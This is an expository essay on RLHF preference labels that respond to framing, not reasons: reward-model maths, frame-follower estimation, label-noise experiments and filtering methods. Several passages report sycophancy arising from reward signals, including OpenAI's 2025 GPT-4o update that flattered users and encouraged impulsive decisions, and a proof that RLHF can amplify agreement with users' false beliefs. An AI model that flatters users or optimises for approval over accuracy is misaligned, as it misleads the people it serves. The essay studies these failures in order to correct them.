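# What to do with human approval that follows framing instead of reasons

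## How an approval fails the test, and what the failure can mean

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer asks people which of two answers from a language model they prefer, or how good a single answer is, and then trains the model to give answers like the ones people approved. These people are raters, and each choice or score that enters the data is a label. The designer is whoever sets up the rating task and decides what happens to the labels.

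The method works to the extent that a label carries information about the answer, and some labels carry very little. A rater may prefer an answer because it appeared on the left of the screen, and would have preferred the other answer if the layout had been reversed. A designer who finds such labels can discard them, give them less weight, average them over several presentations, estimate what the rater would have preferred without the distortion, or ask the rater again. These options produce different training signals and leave different amounts of the decision to the rater. Choosing among them requires some idea of what went wrong, which is often hard to tell.

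### From labels to scores

A language model in training produces far more answers than people could rate. Designers therefore usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' judgments and give any answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a rater chooses A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

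where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The difference $r_A - r_B$ is the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives A an even chance, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. In the other direction, the gap equals the log-odds of choosing A: if 80% of raters choose A, the gap that fits is ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.39.

Training starts from arbitrary scores and adjusts them so that the choices raters made become more probable under the formula. For each pair the loss is $-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is large when the reward model gave the rejected answer a much higher score. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well. Some methods don't use a separate reward model. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used one of these, Direct Preference Optimization, which puts the same logistic function of a difference directly into the language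 model's own loss. In that loss, the score is replaced by a measure of how much more probable an answer has become since preference training began.

The formula contains only a score for A and a score for B, so any effect that the screen layout or the question's wording has on choices ends up in those scores.

### The two halves of the test

A frame is a feature of the presentation that the designer assumes has no bearing on which answer is better, such as the order of the answers or the choice between two synonyms in the question. A reason is a feature of the answer or its situation that affects whether the answer deserves approval, such as a factual error. To pass the reason-sensitivity test, approval should stay the same when only the frame changes (the frame half) and change when the reasons change (the reason half). A label that fails either half is a failing label.

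A rater can meet one demand and not the other. A rater who approves everything produces worthless labels, because a dangerous answer gets the same approval as a good one. Yet a designer who checked only for framing effects would rank this rater above all others, since reordering or rewording the answers never changes the verdict. Other raters respond to both reasons and framing, marking an answer down for a factual error and again for appearing second.

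There is a little evidence on both halves of the test. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. The raters judged requests, not a model's answers, but the test applies in the same way. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found seven pairs of closely similar prompts among the 150. They judged that three pairs made the same request in different words, so a rater should score both prompts alike. In the other four pairs, they judged one prompt to be more harmful.

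On the equivalent pairs, 70.8% of raters' paired scores were within 15 points of each other. On the non-equivalent pairs, by the definitions in the paper's appendix, only 27.0% differed by more than 15 points in the expected direction, 7.9% differed by that much in the wrong direction, and 65.1% differed by 15 points or less. At face value, raters failed the reason half of the test much more often than the frame half.

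That reading is probably too harsh. In one pair, the prompts ask how to win a young person's trust online and differ only in whether the target is under 12 or aged 14 to 16. The average scores were 85.9 and 79.5. A rater who puts both near the top of the scale may have noticed the difference in age but had no room left to express it. To apply the reason half of the test, a designer needs a view on how far approval should move as well as in which direction, and people will disagree about that more than about whether screen position matters.

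### A tag that carries no information

In a hypothetical test, raters choose between two answers, A and B, to the same question. A coin toss determines whether each rater sees an "expert-written" tag on A, so the tag carries no information about A. Of the raters who don't see the tag, 30% choose A, compared with 90% of those who do.

Each rater sees only one version, but these two percentages are enough to divide the raters into groups if we assume what Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, call frame monotonicity. This means that a frame moves everyone it affects in the same direction. Here, the tag moves some raters to A and none away from it. The coin makes the tagged and untagged raters alike, apart from chance, so 30% of all raters would choose A without the tag, and by monotonicity they would also choose it with the tag. The 10% who choose B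 despite the tag would also choose B without it. The remaining 60% would choose A with the tag and B without it.

| Group | Choice without the tag | Choice with the tag | Share of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | 30% |
| Always B | B | B | 10% |
| Frame-followers | B | A | 60% |

Consistent raters choose the same option, whether A or B, under every frame tried. Frame-followers choose whichever option the tag points to.

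The split depends on monotonicity. Suppose 5% of raters distrust experts and choose A only when it has no tag. The same 30% and 90% then come from 25% who always choose A, 5% who always choose B, 65% who follow the tag and the 5% who defy it. Goldin and Reck developed this reasoning for consumer decisions. In their opening example, 40% of a hypothetical internet company's customers share their data when they have to opt in, and 65% share it when they have to opt out. The same subtraction gives 40% who share under either policy, 35% who share under neither and 25% who follow the default.

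Goldin and Reck assume that consistent choosers' choices reveal their preferences. This is weaker than the usual assumption in economics, which covers everyone's choices, but it can still fail. For example, a rater who always picks the longer of two answers without reading them will choose A over a shorter B with or without the tag, and so counts as consistent. The test can't detect a bias that operates under every frame the designer tries.

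The untagged choices fit a reward gap of ln(0.30/0.70), about −0.85, which puts B ahead. The tagged choices fit ln(0.90/0.10), about +2.20, which puts A ahead. The untagged choices may not show what raters really prefer either. Many frames have no neutral setting (one of two answers has to come first), and for effects of defaults and ordering, Goldin and Reck see little reason to trust that any observed frame brings out everyone's real preference. Even where a neutral setting exists, a rater who sees no tag may still be guessing. The choices are compatible with all of the 60% who follow the frame preferring A, all of them preferring B, or none of them having a preference, so what the reward model should learn about A and B depends on what sort of raters they are.

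### Five causes of a failing label

Ghafouri and colleagues offer a taxonomy drawn from survey research and the psychology of decisions. They tried it on PRISM, a dataset presented in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). For that dataset, 1,500 people in 75 countries held live conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. In 44 cases, a rater gave the same answer by the same model to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on different occasions.

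The most common diagnosis, in 25 of the 44, was a non-attitude, which means the rater has no view and answers only because the task requires it. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same policy question, asked months apart, were nearly uncorrelated. One PRISM rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. A rater with a non-attitude has no latent preference, designers' usual term for the preference supposed to lie beneath the answers that frames produce. A frame-follower of this sort chose A because the tag was the only thing to go on, and Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude that rater's label or give it less weight.

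In 14 cases they diagnosed a constructed preference, one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, a model declined to take a side on whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the same rater scored the reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply is both balanced and evasive, so both scores reflect something real about it, unlike in the greeting case. Which quality matters more to the rater depends on the moment. The recommended response is to change how raters are asked, for instance by having them score separate qualities instead of giving one overall verdict.

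Four cases looked like measurement artifacts, failures of the task. In one, a model repeated a user's question word for word, and the same rater scored the reply 47 once and 1 the other time. Presumably the rater did not read the reply before giving it 47. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains most inconsistency, since the PluriHarms raters they studied had passed attention checks. That argument has some force, but a rater can pass a few checks and still lose focus at some point in 150 prompts.

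The test cannot detect one kind of measurement artifact. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another may take it to mean comforting. Each will answer consistently under every frame, but the designer will still be adding up scores on two different scales.

The last of the 44 reflected a genuine preference that had not yet settled. A model agreed with a user's statement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, and the rater gave the reply scores of 63 and 85. Someone can care about whether an AI system should endorse political statements and still waver on the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues would keep the label as a training signal in this case.

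These diagnoses warrant some caution because the researchers assigned them by reading the material, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about that type of content. This method made it likely from the start that generic content, such as greetings and thanks, would be classed as non-attitudes, as all 18 cases were. The researchers also acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce exactly the same scores. The scores alone may therefore not separate the four categories, even though the categories call for different treatments.

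A fifth possible cause is that the test itself is faulty because the supposed frame carried information. Goldin and Reck give the example of someone who picks hot chocolate over ice cream in one setting and the reverse in another. If the settings are winter and summer, the choices are consistent and the season was never a frame. Similarly, if real experts had written the answers with the tag, following it could be sensible. Because a coin assigned the tag, it carried no information about who wrote the answer, but the raters may not know that. A rater who takes the tag for honest testimony is mistaken about the tag, which is different from being indifferent to quality.

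Some tests in the data may also be faulty. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each seed prompt, graded from harmless to plainly harmful, and allowed up to two versions of the same seed into the final set. Two prompts that look like paraphrases may therefore be versions of one seed that were written to differ in harm. One of the pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues treat as equivalent concerns a nuclear reactor. One prompt asks for steps to override the controls and ignore the alarms, and the other asks for a plan to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Their average ratings were 79.6 and 64.7. Alarming vocabulary could explain the gap, or raters may have noticed a real difference in recklessness.

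The repeated greeting in PRISM raises a similar doubt. In the first turn of a PRISM conversation, the rater scores up to four models' answers together. A rater who used the scale to compare answers could give the same greeting a low score beside three warmer ones and a high score beside three broken ones without answering at random.

### How often it happens

For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues report 136 inconsistencies, meaning pairs of near-identical material to which one rater gave scores at least 15 points apart. These make up 19.9% of the similar pairs, which implies 683 similar pairs in all. Of the 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater was scoring two different texts, and a difference of 15 points may be what the reason half of the test requires. The 44 strictest cases avoid this problem, but they give no base rate, because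 the classification covered only inconsistent pairs.

An appendix to the same paper gives a very different rate for PRISM. With the same similarity threshold and the same 15 points, it lists 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933, or 54.9%. The researchers refer to a wider pool of candidate pairs but don't explain what widened it. The pairs probably come from PRISM's procedure, in which people score several models' answers to the same opening prompt. PRISM's 8,011 conversations contain 27,172 exchanges and 68,371 scored answers. Exchanges after the opening turn have two answers each, which leaves about 3.75 answers per opening prompt. These yield roughly 42,000 pairs of different answers to the same prompt, close to the appendix's total. If so, the 54.9% mostly measures how often people score different models' answers differently, which is what the scores are for.

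The appendix contains another hint in the same direction. The rate is 54.0% when prompts need only be loosely similar and 54.8% when the similarity is perfect. If differences between the prompts were driving the scores apart, the rate should fall as the prompts become more alike. It doesn't, so the differences probably lie in the answers. Until someone shows otherwise, 54.9% should not be read as the share of labels that fail.

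In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 paired ratings (35.7%) were at least 15 points apart. About 106 of those, calculated from the paper's breakdown, were not failures, because the pairs were not equivalent and the scores moved in the direction the researchers expected. The equivalent pairs give a better measure. Of their 281 paired ratings, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points and another 12.5% by 16 to 30.

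Even the 16.7% rests on little data. PluriHarms supplied seven usable pairs, and a single researcher judged three of them equivalent. The rate was 24.2% for the reactor pair, 22.2% for a pair about finding security flaws in an app and 5.0% for a harmless pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. In the security pair, more than a fifth of raters moved by over 30 points, but the two averages were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3) because about as much movement went one way as the other. This looks more like raters without a settled view than the effect of the tag, which draws people towards one answer. A designer would be wrong to assume monotonicity there.

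The cut-off also makes a large difference. In a looser pool of 3,000 PluriHarms pairs, the fixed 15-point rule marks 37.3% as inconsistent, while a stricter rule, which requires a difference of twice the standard deviation of the rater's own differences, marks 14.7%. In a small survey that Ghafouri and colleagues ran with new participants, two of the 15 (about 13%) changed their ratings by 15 points or more on reworded prompts.

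The Bradley-Terry formula uses who won, which slider points show only indirectly. PRISM-X comes closer to measuring wins. It brought back 530 people from the original PRISM sample to talk to four models at once, and in each trial they both ranked the four conversations and rated them on a slider. The highest-rated conversation was also the top-ranked one in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. In roughly three trials out of ten, the favourite changed with the form of the question, even though the same person was judging the same conversations in the same sitting. Some of those will have been near-ties, in which a small variation in judgement is enough to change the winner.

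These numbers are evidence that failing labels are not rare, at least where the content is contested or there is little to judge, but none of them estimates the rate for RLHF data in general.

### Why most datasets cannot show which labels fail

All the counts above depend on one rater judging the same or nearly the same thing twice. Ordinary preference data rarely contain such repeat judgments. A rater usually sees an item once, in one layout and wording, and the designer gets one label. That label looks the same whether it came from a firm preference, a passing one or none.

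Suppose 200 raters take part in the tag example, 100 with the tag and 100 without. Given monotonicity, the 10 raters who choose B despite the tag must be consistent, and so must the 30 who choose A without it. Goldin and Reck describe these people as choosing against the frame. The designer therefore knows that these 40 labels came from consistent raters. The other 160 raters went with the frame. Of these, 120 were frame-followers and 40 were consistent raters whose preference happened to agree with the frame, but the designer can't tell which are which. The designer can identify even the first 40 only because the tag was varied at random and there is a record of who saw it. If every rater had seen the tag, the data would show 90% approval for A and no sign that the tag had influenced anyone.

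Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict raters' inconsistency from demographic, political and psychological traits and found almost no relationship, so a designer cannot use these traits to screen out raters who are likely to fail. The designer also cannot safely assume that the failures cancel out, since removing the less consistent PluriHarms raters changes the majority verdict on some prompts.

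PluriHarms and PRISM allowed a check more or less by accident. Some near-duplicates survived the selection of prompts for PluriHarms, and people in PRISM said "Hello" to chatbots more than once. Planting repeats on purpose would be cheap. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, showing raters 5% of items a second time adds $250 to a $5,000 rating task. These repeats expose raters whose answers change, but they don't show whether such a rater had no view or was making up a new one each time. An unchanged repeat also won't catch a frame-follower, who sees the same tag and gives the same answer both times.

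## What failing labels do to a reward model when they stay in

A designer who can't tell which labels fail, or who never checks, trains the reward model on all of them. Any treatment of failing labels has to do better than training on everything, and sometimes it won't. Some errors only make training more expensive, because the designer has to buy more labels to get the same result. Other errors make the reward model learn something false, and it will learn the same false thing more precisely if the designer buys more labels.

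### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose raters prefer A to B with probability $p$, and something unrelated to the answers, such as a slip of the mouse, reverses each label with probability $e$. A recorded vote for A is then either an intact vote for A or a reversed vote for B:

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$. The majority's margin over one half shrinks by the factor $1-2e$, but the same side keeps the majority as long as $e$ is below one half.

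With $p$ = 0.80 and $e$ = 0.20, A's recorded share falls to 68% and the reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The gap shrinks more for lopsided pairs. If 99% of raters prefer A, it falls from 4.60 to 1.35, and at this flip rate even unanimous raters would produce a gap of only 1.39. The reward model still ranks A first, but in the 80% case the designer needs about 2.8 times as many labels to establish this, because A's lead over an even split is 0.6 times as large and the number of labels required is inversely proportional to the square of that lead.

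A designer who knows the flip rate $e$ can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of the Direct Preference Optimization loss that does this. The correction divides by $1-2e$, so it fails when $e$ is one half, where the labels carry no information.

With enough data, a high rate of random error can be tolerable. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model in place of raters and sampled its choices from the Bradley-Terry formula. About a third of the 300,000 labels (33.6%) favoured the answer that the large model scored lower. Smaller reward models trained on these labels still picked better answers as the number of comparisons grew, and the gains followed the same type of curve as with noiseless labels. The test was favourable because the noise came from the same formula that the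 reward models were fitting.

Now suppose that raters lean towards answers with a particular feature, such as a claim of expertise, whether or not it makes the answer better. Let $f$ be 1 for an answer with the feature and 0 for one without, and let $b$ be the size of the lean in log-odds:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + b\,(f_A - f_B)\big)$$

Scores of $r + bf$ reproduce these choices exactly, so training moves the scores there. Nothing in the labels separates the bonus from merit.

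In the running example, the expert tag gives A a bonus of about 3.04, so the untreated gap is −0.85 without the tag and +2.20 with it. Increasing the number of tagged raters from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the gap from about 0.33 to about 0.03, but the estimate stays at +2.20. If the labels stay in, whoever chose whether to display the tag therefore decides which answer wins, rather than the raters.

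In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove when a reward model will favour sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They assume unlimited data and a reward model that can match the raters' choices exactly. They consider pairs of answers, one agreeing with the user and one correcting them. The reward model scores the agreeing answers higher on average exactly when the raters' log-odds of choosing them, averaged over the pairs, are positive. This can happen even if raters prefer correction in most pairs, and the reverse is also possible. If 60% of raters choose the agreeing answer in each of nine pairs but only 1% do in a tenth, the average log-odds are −0.09, so the correcting answers score slightly higher on average.

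The same weakness in raters can add random noise to the labels or bias them toward a feature such as length. Suppose 20% of raters always pick the answer on the left, and the rest prefer A 80% of the time. If the software shuffles the positions, A wins 74% of comparisons, just as if someone had flipped 10% of the labels at random. If the layout always puts the longer answer on the left, those raters' labels favor longer answers. The effect depends on whether the frame, here the position, varies independently of the features that the reward model can detect.

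Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared the two types directly. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on preference data from the AI company Anthropic, after flipping some labels either at random or in a pattern that favoured shorter answers. These are the accuracies they report for ordinary Direct Preference Optimization:

| Labels flipped | Random flips | Flips that favour shorter answers |
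|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Patterned flips in 10% of the labels did more harm than random flips in 40%. The exact sizes of these effects are not very reliable, since accuracy rose when patterned flips increased from 10% to 20% of the labels, which suggests large variation between runs. A variant of the method designed for noisy labels still reached 58.8% accuracy under 40% random flips but fell to 44.9%, worse than chance, under patterned flips.

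### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, deliberately corrupted training labels to measure the effect on reward models. The study used HH-RLHF, the same Anthropic collection, in which raters chose between two replies in conversations that tested helpfulness or harmlessness. The dataset has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected replies in a random 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the training pairs. At each level, Wu trained five reward models from DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and three from Gemma-2-2B (2 billion).

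The reward margin is the average gap in score between the chosen and rejected replies in the test pairs. On a curve fitted to the results, it fell to half its clean value at 16.3% corruption for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen reply gets the higher score, fell much more slowly. For DeBERTa, it dropped by 0.9 points at 10% corruption, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%, and reached chance only at 50%.

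Wu treats this as a warning that the usual metric misses the damage. The flip formula predicts much the same pattern, since accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap, and random flips preserve the signs if the flip rate is below one half. It also makes the shrinking margin look less alarming, because a reward model with every gap cut in half would rank answers exactly as before. But under the formula, the flip rate that halves the gap is 25% for near-ties and lower for lopsided pairs, so Gemma's 32.6% needs another explanation. Perhaps one pass through the data left the scores short of an exact fit.

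Corruption also changed which reply DeBERTa ranked higher. Its ranking differed from the clean model's in 11.3% of test pairs at 10% corruption and 20.4% at 30%. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points at 10% corruption, roughly 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Two clean models trained from different random starts would probably also differ on some pairs.

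The reward model also relied more on length as corruption increased. The correlation between a reply's length and its score was 0.16 in the clean model, 0.22 at 10% corruption and 0.29 at 30%. At 50%, the scores clustered near zero, but their order followed length more closely than before, with a rank correlation of 0.39. A model can't learn that longer is better from labels when a random half of the pairs are swapped, so this tendency presumably came from the pretrained network or the training procedure.

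Wu also chose which 30% of pairs to swap by their margins. Swapping the pairs with the widest margins left most of the signal intact and changed 23% of DeBERTa's verdicts. Swapping the closest pairs changed 40%, almost as many as the 43.7% that changed when half of all labels were wrong. Framing should tip close calls most easily, so the labels it flips are probably the more damaging kind.

Wu suggests that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs, but the Bradley-Terry loss only partly supports this. Each pair moves the scores in proportion to $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$, where the gap is the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's. This factor is 0.5 for a tie and 0.05 for a correctly labelled pair with a gap of 3. Swapping that clear pair's label raises the factor to 0.95, which ought to make errors on clear pairs more harmful than errors on close ones. The result is worth taking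 seriously, but it needs a better explanation before anyone relies on it as a general rule.

To test whether worse scores lead to worse answers, Wu used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A clean reward model, used as the gold standard, graded the picks for 200 prompts, with N up to 64. Picks by the clean model improved the gold score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption rose and was about zero at 50%.

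Even so, every corrupted model gave its own picks higher scores as N grew. This would happen with any scoring rule, including random numbers, because the highest of 64 scores tends to exceed the highest of 4. But a developer who watches only these scores will see steady progress where there is none.

These results only partly apply to framing. Wu swapped labels without regard to framing, so the main experiment measures the effect of random errors. A frame that favours one kind of answer could do more damage at the same error rate. The gold standard is a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, so the experiment treats any framing effect in the original labels as correct.

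Those labels were already noisy. Wu notes that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time and infers a baseline noise of 10 to 15%. That estimate looks low, because if two people err independently and equally often on questions with a right answer, 63% agreement implies that each is wrong about 25% of the time. Both reward models are also much smaller than commercial ones, which may be less affected by corrupted labels.

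### How a language model learns to supply the frame

A language model can adopt an expert's tone, agree with the user or write longer answers, though it can't put a tag on the rater's screen. If the reward model gives higher scores for any of these behaviors, training will produce more of it.

RLHF usually penalises a language model for moving away from its starting behaviour. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$ and rescales. Adding a bonus of $b$ to the score for some feature therefore multiplies the odds of that feature by $e^{b/\lambda}$, all else being equal. Random labelling error instead shrinks the gaps between scores. Halving every gap is equivalent to doubling the penalty, so the language model moves less.

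A small bias in raters' labels can greatly change how a model answers. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) give an illustrative example in which raters' support for one style of answer rises from 50% to 53%, a reward gap of only 0.12. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, that style goes from 5% of answers to 15%, and if $\lambda$ is 0.05, it goes from 5% to 37%. They worry that distressing working conditions may push raters towards emotionally validating answers, though nobody has yet shown this in preference data. If it happens, measuring agreement between raters won't reveal it, because raters working under the same conditions would share the bias.

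Shapira and colleagues tested how reward scores affect behaviour. They took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection produced more sycophancy on those prompts and less on the others. Which kind of reply scored higher on average therefore predicted the direction in which optimisation moved the answers. The experiment doesn't establish that the raters' bias caused agreeing replies to score higher, because it used existing reward models.

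OpenAI met the problem in a released product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

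Giving user ratings more weight can turn a penalty for flattery into a reward. Suppose the primary signal takes 0.3 off the score for flattery and user ratings add 0.5. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings have a weight of 0.2, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.14. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, flattery raises the combined score by 0.02, and training starts to favour it.

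OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not stop the update. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and launched based on the users' response. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

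The case doesn't prove that failing labels caused the behaviour. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, it had made several changes at once, and nobody had checked whether the same users would have approved the same content without the flattery, which some of them may have wanted.

A later case shows that a reward meant for one setting can change a model's answers in others. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' growing use of goblin metaphors to a reward signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that signal scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and the habit also spread to responses that didn't use the personality.

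OpenAI removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, and its training examples contained many of the creatures. OpenAI doesn't say that human ratings produced the signal, so the case is relevant to what happens after a reward model picks up an irrelevant feature, and to how removing the source can come too late.

### Telling whether a treatment has helped

Suppose a designer treats the failing labels and the reward model's accuracy drops. Whether that is bad news depends on where the test labels came from. In the tag example, two reward models would score as follows:

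| Reward model | Accuracy on tagged test labels | Accuracy on untagged test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the tag (A ahead by 2.20) | 90% | 30% |
| Trained without the tag (B ahead by 0.85) | 10% | 70% |

Each model does best on labels collected under the same framing as its training labels. If a designer's test labels came from the tagged interface, a treatment that put B ahead would lower measured accuracy from 90% to 10%, and the designer would probably abandon it. OpenAI's trial with users had a similar weakness, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were part of the new training signal and also among the metrics for such trials.

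A fairer test randomly assigns raters to label the same items under several frames and reports results for each frame separately. Pooled accuracy would favour whichever treatment averages over the frames.

The designer can then look at the pairs whose winner changes under the treatment. If most raters prefer the same answer under every frame, the change is probably damage. If the majority preference reverses with the frame, as it does with the tag, no score can match both majorities, and the change reflects a decision about which frame to trust. The test can't determine which frame to trust, since the frame-followers may prefer either answer.

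The margin between two answers' scores can reveal damage even when their order hasn't changed. On pairs where the frame makes no difference, a treatment should leave the margins about as wide as before relative to the overall spread of scores. The comparison has to be relative because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which answer best-of-N selects. Where the frame is part of the text, the designer can also score the same answer with and without it, for instance in an expert's tone and a plain one, and the gap between the two scores should be close to zero.

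Wu could detect 20% corruption every time by comparing individual models with clean ones, but a designer who suspects the original labels has no clean model to compare against.

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the raters' choices. When it gives A an 80% chance, about 80% of raters should choose A. The model trained with the tag predicts 90% for A, which is correct for raters who see the tag but 60 points too high for those who don't. Good calibration under one frame is therefore weak evidence in a reward model's favor. A treatment that tries to recover what raters would prefer without a bias may deliberately produce a model that is miscalibrated under every frame, and its designer needs other evidence to justify the miscalibration.

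The half of the test that concerns reasons applies to reward models too, so the designer should also insert a factual error into a good answer and confirm that its score falls.

A single item rarely provides enough data to show whether framing changed raters' choices. With 25 raters per frame, the standard error is 10 points on a share near 50% and about 14 points on the difference between two frames. An effect as large as the tag's would be clear from one pair, but detecting a shift from 45% to 55% would take many pairs.

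## Discarding the labels that fail

The simplest option is to leave failing labels out of the training data. This loses no information if raters follow an expert tag because they have no view about the answers. But if they do have a view, discarding their labels means training only on labels from raters who were harder to sway, and those raters may prefer a different answer.

### Labels, items and raters

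A designer can drop a single label, a pair or a rater. Dropping a label removes one rater's choice on one pair. Dropping a pair removes every rater's label on it, including those from raters with a firm preference. Dropping a rater removes all of that person's labels, even those that no framing would have changed.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest all three, depending on where the failures occur. They would leave out any item on which most raters are inconsistent. In the tag example, 60% of raters follow the frame, so this rule would remove the comparison of A and B altogether. The reward model would then have to score the two answers using what it had learned from other pairs.

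Dropping raters requires a reliable consistency score for each person, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. Even with 20 items, the score can be unreliable. If the cut-off is 14 matching choices out of 20, a rater who gives the same answer 80% of the time has a 9% chance of falling below it. A rater who does so only 60% of the time has a 25% chance of staying in.

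The same person may also give good labels on one day and poor ones on another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that research on rater bias has concentrated on fairly stable characteristics of raters, and they also consider how working conditions may change one rater's behavior. Where those changes are the problem, dropping the affected sessions makes more sense than dropping the rater.

An easier way to filter labels is by strength of preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, participants compared two answers on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later and favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" verdicts were less stable, so the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. But this filter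 selects for confidence, and a rater who trusts an expert tag may be very confident.

### Estimating what consistent raters prefer

Before dropping the raters who follow the framing, a designer would like to know who they are. Showing every rater both versions of an item would identify them, but it doubles the number of labels to buy, and Goldin and Reck warn that the order in which people see the frames may affect their choices. Their own method needs only one label per rater.

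It keeps only the labels that go against the frame, which under monotonicity come from consistent raters. In the test with 100 untagged and 100 tagged raters, these are the 30 for A without the tag and the 10 for B despite it, and the designer discards the other 160. Writing $Y(0)$ for the share who choose A without the tag and $Y(1)$ for the share who choose it with the tag, the share of consistent raters who prefer A is

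$$\frac{Y(0)}{Y(0) + 1 - Y(1)} = \frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.10} = 75\%$$

The denominator is the share of all raters who are consistent, here 40%. The corresponding reward gap is ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. This puts A ahead, but by less than the tagged labels did (2.20), while the untagged labels put A behind (−0.85).

Training on the 40 surviving labels gives this gap only because equal numbers of raters saw each version. If 150 raters saw the tag and 50 did not, 15 would choose B despite the tag and 15 would choose A without it, which looks like a tie. The designer can correct this by dividing each count by the number of raters who saw that version.

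The method is also wasteful, since about 40 of the 160 discarded labels come from consistent raters whose preference agreed with the frame. The standard error of the gap is 0.34, but it would be 0.16 if all 200 raters were consistent and split in the same proportions. The designer therefore needs about four times as many labels for the same precision.

Goldin and Reck rely on four assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning in the tag example | What goes wrong without it |
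|---|---|---|
| Frame separability | The tag doesn't change which answer a rater really prefers | Following the tag may be a sensible response to information |
| Frame exogeneity | Who sees the tag has nothing to do with how they would choose | The two groups may differ because they contain different people |
| Consistency principle | Raters who choose the same answer with and without the tag prefer that answer | The 75% may reflect another bias, such as a habit of picking longer answers |
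| Frame monotonicity | The tag pushes nobody away from A | Some raters who defy the tag pass for consistent ones |

Tossing a coin to decide who sees the tag guarantees exogeneity. No procedure guarantees the other three assumptions, though a designer can sometimes detect when one fails. For example, monotonicity is false if any group of raters chooses A less often with the tag than without it.

A mild failure of monotonicity does limited damage. In the earlier variant with 5% of raters who distrust experts, 25% always choose A and 5% always choose B, so 83% of the truly consistent raters prefer A. The formula still gives 75%. Raters are assigned a version by coin flip, so these defiers add equally to both sides of the count and pull the estimate towards one half. The estimate still identifies the majority correctly but understates its size.

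If a frame moved as many raters towards A as away from it, $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ would be equal, and the formula would count every rater as consistent even though the frame had changed some of their answers. Rewording similarly moved scores both ways on the PluriHarms prompts about security flaws.

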